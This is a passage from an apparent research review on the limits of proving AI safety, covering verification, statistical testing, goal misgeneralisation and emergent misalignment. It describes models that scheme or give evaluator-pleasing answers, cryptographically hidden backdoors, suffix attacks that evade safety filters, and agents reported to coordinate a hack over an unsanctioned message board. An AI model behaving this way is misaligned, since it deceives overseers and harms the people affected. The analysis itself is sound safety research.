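where the dot product is negative if the two gradients form an angle of more than 90 degrees. Yao supports the claim that they generally do with a sketch of an argument and no measurements. Even at such angles, a step exists that improves both, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions: scale each gradient to length one, add them, and move along the sum. The claim, if true, is therefore a warning against training for capability alone. Developers who train for both still need a measure of safety that they can calculate, and it will cover only the examples they have.

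### Networks that can imitate any function

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that, given enough units, they can imitate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. Yao (2025) argues in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that every useful network must therefore be dense with "catastrophes", inputs at which a tiny change causes a large change in behaviour.

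The central theorem assumes a network drawn at random from all those up to a certain size. It also assumes that large random networks resemble typical smooth functions, and that typical smooth functions have singularities almost everywhere, an idea Yao attributes to the mathematician Hassler Whitney. But training does not draw networks at random, and a network that can approximate an unstable function hasn't necessarily learned one. Whitney's singularities are also much milder than the argument requires. They are points where a function's derivative degenerates, as at a hilltop, and for typical smooth functions they form isolated points, curves or other thin sets.

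Yao counts the boundaries at which units switch on in networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. He calculates that in a network with 100 units and two inputs, a change of 0.01 makes about 43% of the input space "catastrophically unstable". Crossing such a boundary can change the slope of the output, but it doesn't make the output jump. For example, if one unit computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x), subtracting the second from the first gives x, a straight line, but Yao's count would still place a catastrophe at zero. By a similar method, he calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003. That limit would exclude even a single unit that always outputs "stop".

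Yao's better evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a badly wrong answer. He takes them as proof that real tasks require unstable functions. But people still classify the altered images correctly, so a stable way of doing the task exists and the networks have failed to learn it. Yao also concedes that networks are useful because ordinary inputs rarely trigger the failures. His argument is more credible as a narrower claim that networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker.

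### Why networks learn arithmetic anyway

Underdetermination applies to everything people learn from experience. The forum question *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible* gives gravity as an example. All the evidence fits theories in which gravity stops working next year or the year after, but people reject those theories because a simpler one fits equally well. The questioner doubts that preferring the simpler theory is safe with language models, whose training can have complicated, unintended effects.

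One reply cites Intel, which lost $475 million in 1994 on processors that divided some numbers incorrectly. Testing a division circuit on every pair of numbers would take longer than a lifetime. Intel began using formal proofs to check its designs and has not had another major recall over a design mistake since.

Intel's engineers had a design to reason about, but Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a neural network offers nothing comparable. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up each answer in a vast table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right. He argues that a network is like the table because its only full description is a list of billions of weights, from which nobody can derive general conclusions.

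The analogy fails for examples the network has never seen. A table holds only the answers somebody put in it, whereas a trained network can learn to add. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. The number of functions that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers elsewhere. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on new problems, but it generalised to them. Larger networks can represent even more wrong functions, yet wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

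Belrose and Pope also report an experiment in which normal training avoided solutions that fit the training images but fail on new ones, even though such solutions were often nearby. Researchers deliberately rewarded an image classifier for failing on images outside its training set. This produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training images and close to chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5% on the new images.

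Training therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some of the rules that fit the examples and not others. If the number of alternative rules were enough to establish Arvan's conclusion, networks couldn't learn language or arithmetic, so the dispute is about which rules this bias favours. Belrose and Pope were replying to a similar counting argument for expecting scheming, in which a system behaves well in training to gain power later. Their examples show that counting the alternatives isn't enough, but they don't show that the bias disfavours scheming. A network that pursues approval generalises as consistently as one that pursues honesty, and either goal might be easy to learn.

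### Errors in competence and errors in aims

Mistakes about the world tend to show up in a system's results. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If developers check its answers against another station, the reporter can score well only if it stops relying on the gauge. Similarly, one commenter in a discussion of *ai as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* notes that evolution worked around the backwards wiring of eyes. On this view, capability generalises further than alignment because failure exposes flaws in capability.

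An error in a system's aims may not lower its marks in training. Suppose someone asks the weather reporter whether the sun was shining, which neither it nor its developers measure directly. One reporter might give its best estimate, while another might give the answer a human evaluator would accept. If the developers can mark only answers about measured quantities, both may get perfect marks in training.

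Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. They assume that the feedback can't depend on facts hidden from the developers and that the strategy is indifferent between agents that remain fully capable in every situation. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a dishonest result.

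The contrast between competence and aims is a matter of degree. Some bad aims get corrected, as when users complain that a chatbot insulted them, and a false belief about an event that never occurs may last indefinitely. The contrast is sharpest when people can't judge the outcome or the situation never appears in training.

Belrose and Pope object to any talk of hidden aims. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and in their view no further fact settles which of the two it is after. But a frog surrounded by black pellets may go hungry whether we describe it as pursuing flies or dots, so the choice of description doesn't make its actions any easier to guarantee.

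### Game agents that learned the wrong goal

Early experiments with small video games showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

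An agent can also pick up a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The success rate alone would therefore have greatly overstated how much the agent pursued coins.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later checked that such failures do not simply reflect incompetence by measuring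 how well its agents achieved the wrong goal, which their training never rewarded. The agents kept enough skill to pursue it.

The CoinRun agent generalised far better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those examples, so the results favour Belrose and Pope's view of training. But the researchers knew that they had to vary the coin's position, and they couldn't have inferred from one game how much variety another would need. In a maze with a piece of cheese as the goal, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

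### Narrow training that changed behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on code with security holes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

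The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that the original team had selected after seeing results, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model's copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

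GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and three more in one run. The table shows the difference in score between the insecure and secure copies, and how much of the coding task each model had learned at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Extra misalignment, run 1 / run 2 | Task learned before misalignment, run 1 / run 2 |
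|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 / 4.42 | 93.3% / 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 / 1.21 | 96.6% / 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | not significant / 2.29 | – / 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | not significant / 2.06 | – / 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | not significant / 1.00 | – / 100% |

Larger models were more susceptible. The correlation between size and extra misalignment was 0.67 when Schreiber and Goldstein used code and 0.90 when they used medical data. The trend is worrying for anyone who hopes that scale will fix generalisation, but 13 models are few, and the consistent cases are all very large. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which larger models were less misaligned, although that result was not statistically significant.

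*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November benchmark study, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with finding it in only two of 12 models. Training data probably explains part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data.

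The researchers consider the effect an avoidable result of overtraining. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. This also counts against a simple version of Yao's claim about gradients, since most of the improvement on the task came before the measured loss of alignment. But early stopping is a weak guarantee. The test used 720 completions per model, which would have about a 0.07% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million completions. When they used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

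Researchers still disagree about why such narrow examples have such broad effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to steer one narrow fine-tuning run towards other solutions by varying the learning schedule. No strong run had better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss, so training seems to have favoured the broad change even though other rules could fit the same data. The activity of a model's units before fine-tuning also partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues is about feedback on behaviour, so it does not apply to this kind of evidence from inside the network.

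## Proving properties of a trained network

A test runs a network on one input at a time. Formal verification uses the network's weights and can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, even if the range contains too many inputs for any computer to try. Underdetermination, the fact that many functions fit the same training examples, does not affect such a proof, because the proof is about the specific function that training produced.

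### From a network to a proof or a counterexample

A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have, and searches for an input in the range whose output violates the property. For example, suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. The range might contain every image in which each pixel value differs from the photograph's by at most a small amount ε. The verifier searches this range for an image that gets a higher score for some other label than for "stop sign". Such an image is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If the verifier shows that no such image exists, the label is correct throughout the range.

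Much of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the operation that each unit applies to its sum. Most networks in this field use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit whose sum is z outputs max(0, z). The unit outputs z if z stays positive throughout the range, and zero if z stays negative. A unit is undecided if z could have either sign.

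The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, has two undecided units. Suppose we want to prove that y is never above 1. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
- y is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

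The bound of 2 is true but too loose to prove the property. It allows for both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but work well in practice. A loose bound is therefore not evidence that a property is false.

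Splitting the range at 0 fixes the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the roles reverse and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds. The bound is also exact, since y = 1 when x = 1.

A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. If z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this line to both units gives

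y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, so linear bounds prove what intervals could not. They can still be loose. For example, three units can produce a triangular bump, ReLU(x + ½) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½), which peaks at ½, but the best linear bounds of this kind only prove that it stays below 1. Splitting the input range once, at x = 0, lowers the bound to ½ in both halves.

All three units in the bump are undecided, so fixing the sign of every one would give up to 2³ = 8 cases, but two were enough. Branch and bound avoids unnecessary cases by splitting a case only if its bound is too loose to prove the property and discarding it as soon as the bound proves it. In the worst case this saves nothing, and k undecided units require up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a billion for k = 30.

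### Why some networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but whether one does is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

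The proof relies on 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can encode these clauses, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the list of clauses. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

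Yao claims that checking that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This is the same difficulty that Katz and colleagues describe, since they ask whether a bad input exists and Yao asks whether none does. A single input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. Certificates for those networks would be so long that a third party would have trouble even reading them.

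Yao also says that the result still holds if a small error rate is tolerated, provided that the tolerance is below the smallest error rate a faulty policy could have. With m input bits, that rate is one in 2ᵐ. Any tolerance below it permits no errors, so this extension adds nothing to the case of perfect safety. The threshold shrinks as m grows, and beyond about 30 bits it is below one in a billion. The result therefore does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion for larger inputs, although Yao concludes that this tolerance falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. For larger inputs of any size, about three billion random tests could distinguish, with 95% confidence, a perfect policy from one that fails on more than one in a billion inputs.

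NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks that someone could give to a verifier, so we might learn little from it about the networks people actually train. Yao replies that capable systems search for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee that covers every input, but it confuses worst-case inputs with worst-case networks, because a system that searches for dangerous inputs does not make its own weights any harder to analyse.

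Someone could deliberately make a trained network's properties harder to prove. Yao describes a policy with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for catastrophic behaviour, that depends on a secret cryptographic key. Finding the trigger would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. This is a serious concern for anyone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. It is less clear that gradient descent would ever produce such a backdoor by itself.

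### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best method must be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more exact conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some problems with n variables. Researchers have used it to derive precise lower bounds for many other problems.

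AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm, which also counts the solutions. The proof has a version in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

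Some published bounds on verifying networks did rely on the hypothesis. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied the method of listing every region of the input space in which a ReLU network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions can grow as

n^((ℓ − 1)d)

They proved that no method could do fundamentally better in general if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. A revised version from September 2026 still contained this result, but the hypothesis was disproved the following month.

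Their other results do not depend on the hypothesis. They proved that several verification problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, in some cases even for networks with only one or two inputs. They also gave evidence that having few inputs does not make large networks easy to verify. This evidence depends on a weaker assumption about how hard a family of search problems is, and the refutation does not settle whether that assumption is true. The proofs by Katz and colleagues and by Yao don't use the hypothesis either.

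Losing a lower bound does not provide a faster verifier. Translating a network into 3-SAT can create far more variables than the network has undecided units, which may cancel any gain from the new algorithms. The new algorithms are also useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

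The worst-case formulas were never good predictors of how hard a particular network is to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the formula above gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. Yet several verifiers now settle all 186 standard questions about these networks in less than two minutes each.

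### Results of the 2026 verification competition

The ACAS Xu questions are part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. Each question specifies a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

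α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
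| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGGNet16, the largest network, but settled only 61.5% of the questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. The image generators are also large, but only five of their input numbers can vary, so far fewer of their units are likely to be undecided.

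The transformers matter most here because language models use the same kind of architecture. Ordinary ReLU networks multiply their inputs by fixed weights, but transformers also multiply input-dependent quantities by each other, which makes linear bounds looser. The team behind the benchmark had already simplified the transformers to two or three layers, and these models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The questions allow each of an image's 3,072 values to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

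The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The transformer benchmark's designers removed images that an easy method could verify and images for which they could find a counterexample, so the remaining questions were unusually hard. Each question also had a time limit of 100 seconds, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet16. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That score is doubtful, because false proofs can't be detected on a benchmark with so few known counterexamples, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

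All these networks are tiny by current standards. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer. The properties proved are also narrow. A proof about one photograph and images very similar to it doesn't cover other photographs, so it falls far short of covering every picture of a stop sign.

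Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce their accuracy. One benchmark uses image classifiers that its designer trained this way. The best classifier for pixel changes of up to 2/255 labelled 85.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify the correct label for only 60.3%. A narrower version had a lower ordinary accuracy, 83.5%, but a higher certified accuracy, 66.0%. The wider network also left more questions unsettled after 1,000 seconds, 14.3% compared with 6.6%. Here the guarantee covered fewer images as ordinary accuracy rose, but this is a single comparison, and on another set of images the wider network did slightly better on both measures.

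AI is reducing the labour of building verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool in second place, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for two months. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. It mostly combined known techniques, so it is evidence that verifiers are becoming easier to build, but not that they can avoid the worst case.

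### Checking the verifier

Verifiers can contain bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and 955 from another entrant, whose author blamed a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, on a benchmark with counterexamples hidden where standard searches are likely to miss them.

Running the network exposes a false counterexample, but the answer "no counterexample exists" needs a certificate. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, provides one. If a set of them has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results produces an obvious contradiction. In the small network above, y equals x when x is between 0 and 1. Suppose y could be at least 1.1 in that range. Adding y ≥ 1.1, x − y = 0 and −x ≥ −1 gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is false. A checker only has to repeat the addition,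 so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for proofs from Marabou, another verifier. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. A proof that needs a separate contradiction for every case can become enormous when the verifier splits the problem into many cases.

Rounding creates a further gap. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, and different computers may round differently. An input very close to the limit can therefore be a counterexample on one machine but not on another. A complete guarantee would have to cover the hardware and software that run the network as well as its weights.

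### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers that track every unit scale poorly to larger networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used a method that needs only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common label. The guarantee covers this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not the original network.

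The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change if the image moves by less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. Raising p₁ to 0.99 and lowering p₂ to 0.01 increases R to 1.16.

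The formula works for any classifier because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of each label can't change much. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the radius is the distance at which the most common label would lose its lead with that classifier.

Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This makes the guarantee weaker than a proof, but the number of copies doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a larger network takes more computation to certify only because each run takes more. Cohen's team could therefore certify a full-sized classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.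 It was certified as correct on 49% of test images for every change smaller than 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, a certified radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by only about 0.0013, roughly a third of one brightness step. The guarantee therefore does not cover a change of one full step in every value, which would have a size of about 1.5.

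Certifying a larger radius takes many more noisy copies. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take some 24 million copies, and 6σ about seven billion. Developers can increase σ instead, but more noise hides more of the image and lowers accuracy. The computation required therefore explodes with the size of the radius instead of the size of the network. The method also needs a meaningful measure of distance between inputs. Adding a little noise to a pixel leaves the picture recognisable, but there is no equally natural way to add a little noise to the word "not".

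### Proofs built on an explanation of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover what calculation a network's weights carry out. Understanding the calculation may let them prove something about the network without checking every input. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

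There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. This proof covers many lists at once by bounding how far the smaller numbers could disturb that process.

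The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which differed in length and in the accuracy they could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Proof length could therefore be used to test an explanation. If the explanation leaves out something important, either the guaranteed accuracy falls or the proof gets longer because it has to check cases.

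The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation describes each group of weights only approximately, and the leftovers look like noise. A proof has to assume that these leftovers combine in the most harmful way. Suppose 1,000 of them each shift the output up or down by 0.01. If their directions are independent, the total shift is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. In a deep network, the errors of one layer also feed into the next, so the guaranteed accuracy can fall to zero even when the network performs almost perfectly.

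Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later studied a slightly harder task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Their networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation of how the networks did this gave a proof three times as fast as trying every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The speedup shows that the explanation captures something real, but with only 14,400 possible inputs, trying them all was already practical.

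The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, responds to the problem of leftover errors by giving up strict proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out its approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument, in their sense, estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. In the example above, it would estimate the total error at about 0.3 instead of allowing for 10. This estimate may be far more useful than the worst-case bound, but an unnoticed connection can make it badly wrong. A backdoor is such a connection, so the method has to find the backdoor's mechanism before its estimate can be trusted. Without a proven limit on the error, a heuristic estimate is not a guarantee in the five-part sense.

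ARC's own tests show how early this work is. In January 2026 it published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they had not fully explained another with 432. Automation may speed this up, as it did for vibecheck, but a method for frontier models would have to work on networks billions of times larger.

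### Properties that nobody has defined formally

A verifier that could handle a trillion weights would still need a property to prove. For image classifiers, the property is an inequality between scores. Some properties of text are also exact, such as "the output never contains this password", but engineers can enforce that one with a filter, without a proof about the network.

A few guarantees for language models go further. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues considered an attacker who adds up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request to evade a safety filter. Their method runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last one to d tokens removed. One of these versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. With d = 20, this takes 21 checks.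 If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, guarding against up to five insertions in a 100-token prompt takes about 79 million checks. The guarantee is sound, but it covers only harmful requests that the filter would catch without the added tokens.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come closest to a formal property related to honesty. One of them has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. Another network turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers for the classifier. The property to check is that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the lists for several rephrasings of a sentence.

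The best verifiers settled all 1,080 of these questions, and the answer was no in 662 of them. A point in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so this doesn't mean that 662 real sentences fooled the classifiers. A new rephrasing may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof covers only a classifier with about 4,000 weights, not the network that produces the numbers. The verifiers have completely solved the mathematical problem here, and the remaining weakness is that a box poorly represents the meaning of a sentence.

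No one has written a formal specification of "does not deceive" for text. If a system tells a driver that a bridge is open, the statement may be honest, mistaken or deceptive, depending on what information the system has and what it is trying to make the driver believe. A rule about outputs alone cannot separate these cases. A rule about the network's internal activity would need a formula for "this network represents the bridge as closed", and nobody has one that reliably holds in new situations. Even with that formula, people would have to decide whether a role-play, a tactful omission or a misleading emphasis counts as deception.

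Developers could replace the definition with a second network trained to recognise deception. A verifier might then prove that the first network never produces an answer that the second would reject. As with the output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, the guarantee would be only as reliable as the system judging the answers.

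## Statistical guarantees from testing

Testing a system for deception requires only that people can recognise a deceptive answer, which they often can, even though nobody has a formula for deception. Testers run the system in a sample of situations, count the failures and calculate how often it is likely to fail in other situations of the same kind. The result is a bound on the probability of failure, which is weaker than a proof. However, the calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it works the same way for networks of any size, from a thousand weights to a trillion.

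### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of every other use. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system's failure rate is 3/n, the probability that it has no failures in n independent trials is about e⁻³, or 5%, and higher failure rates make this probability smaller. When n trials produce no failures, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that at most about one in twenty systems with failure rates above 3/n would pass the test. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how common systems above the limit were before testing.

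Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 6.9 million, but a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials at the same confidence. The number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the limit on the failure rate, so testing scales poorly as guarantees become stricter.

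A failure rate of one in a million may also be far too high. A service used a billion times a day would still fail a thousand times a day. To show that a system will fail less than once, on average, over some period, testers need three times as many failure-free trials as there are uses in that period. For a year of this service, that is about 1.1 trillion trials, which would take roughly three times as much computing as the year's use.

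The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the judge catches only one failure in ten, three million trials with no reported failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The trials must also be independent. When runs can influence one another, a thousand of them may provide little more information than one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

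### Bounds that tighten with scale

The rule of three applies to a system that developers fixed before the test. They can't apply it to the training examples, because training chose the weights for doing well on exactly those. Generalisation bounds correct for this choice. Suppose training could have produced any of 2ᴸ networks, where L is the number of bits needed to store the weights. One particular network with failure rate p passes n examples with probability at most e^(−pn), so the chance that any network that bad passes them all is at most 2ᴸ × e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ, the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong, gives

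p = (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With L = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is the rule of three again. The argument from underdetermination relies on the huge number of networks that might fit the data. The bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, which enough data can outweigh.

A language model's loss is never zero, so it needs a more elaborate version. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived one for the average loss in predicting the next token:

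expected loss ≤ training loss + C × ln V + Σ × √C + √(2C) + rounding gap

C is the right-hand side of the previous formula with n equal to the number of training tokens, apart from a negligible extra term. V is the number of different tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) accounts for mixing a little random guessing into the predictions so that no token gets a probability of zero. Storing each weight in only a few bits keeps L small, and the rounding gap is the loss this adds. The bound holds for the copy of the model with rounded weights and mixed-in random guessing.

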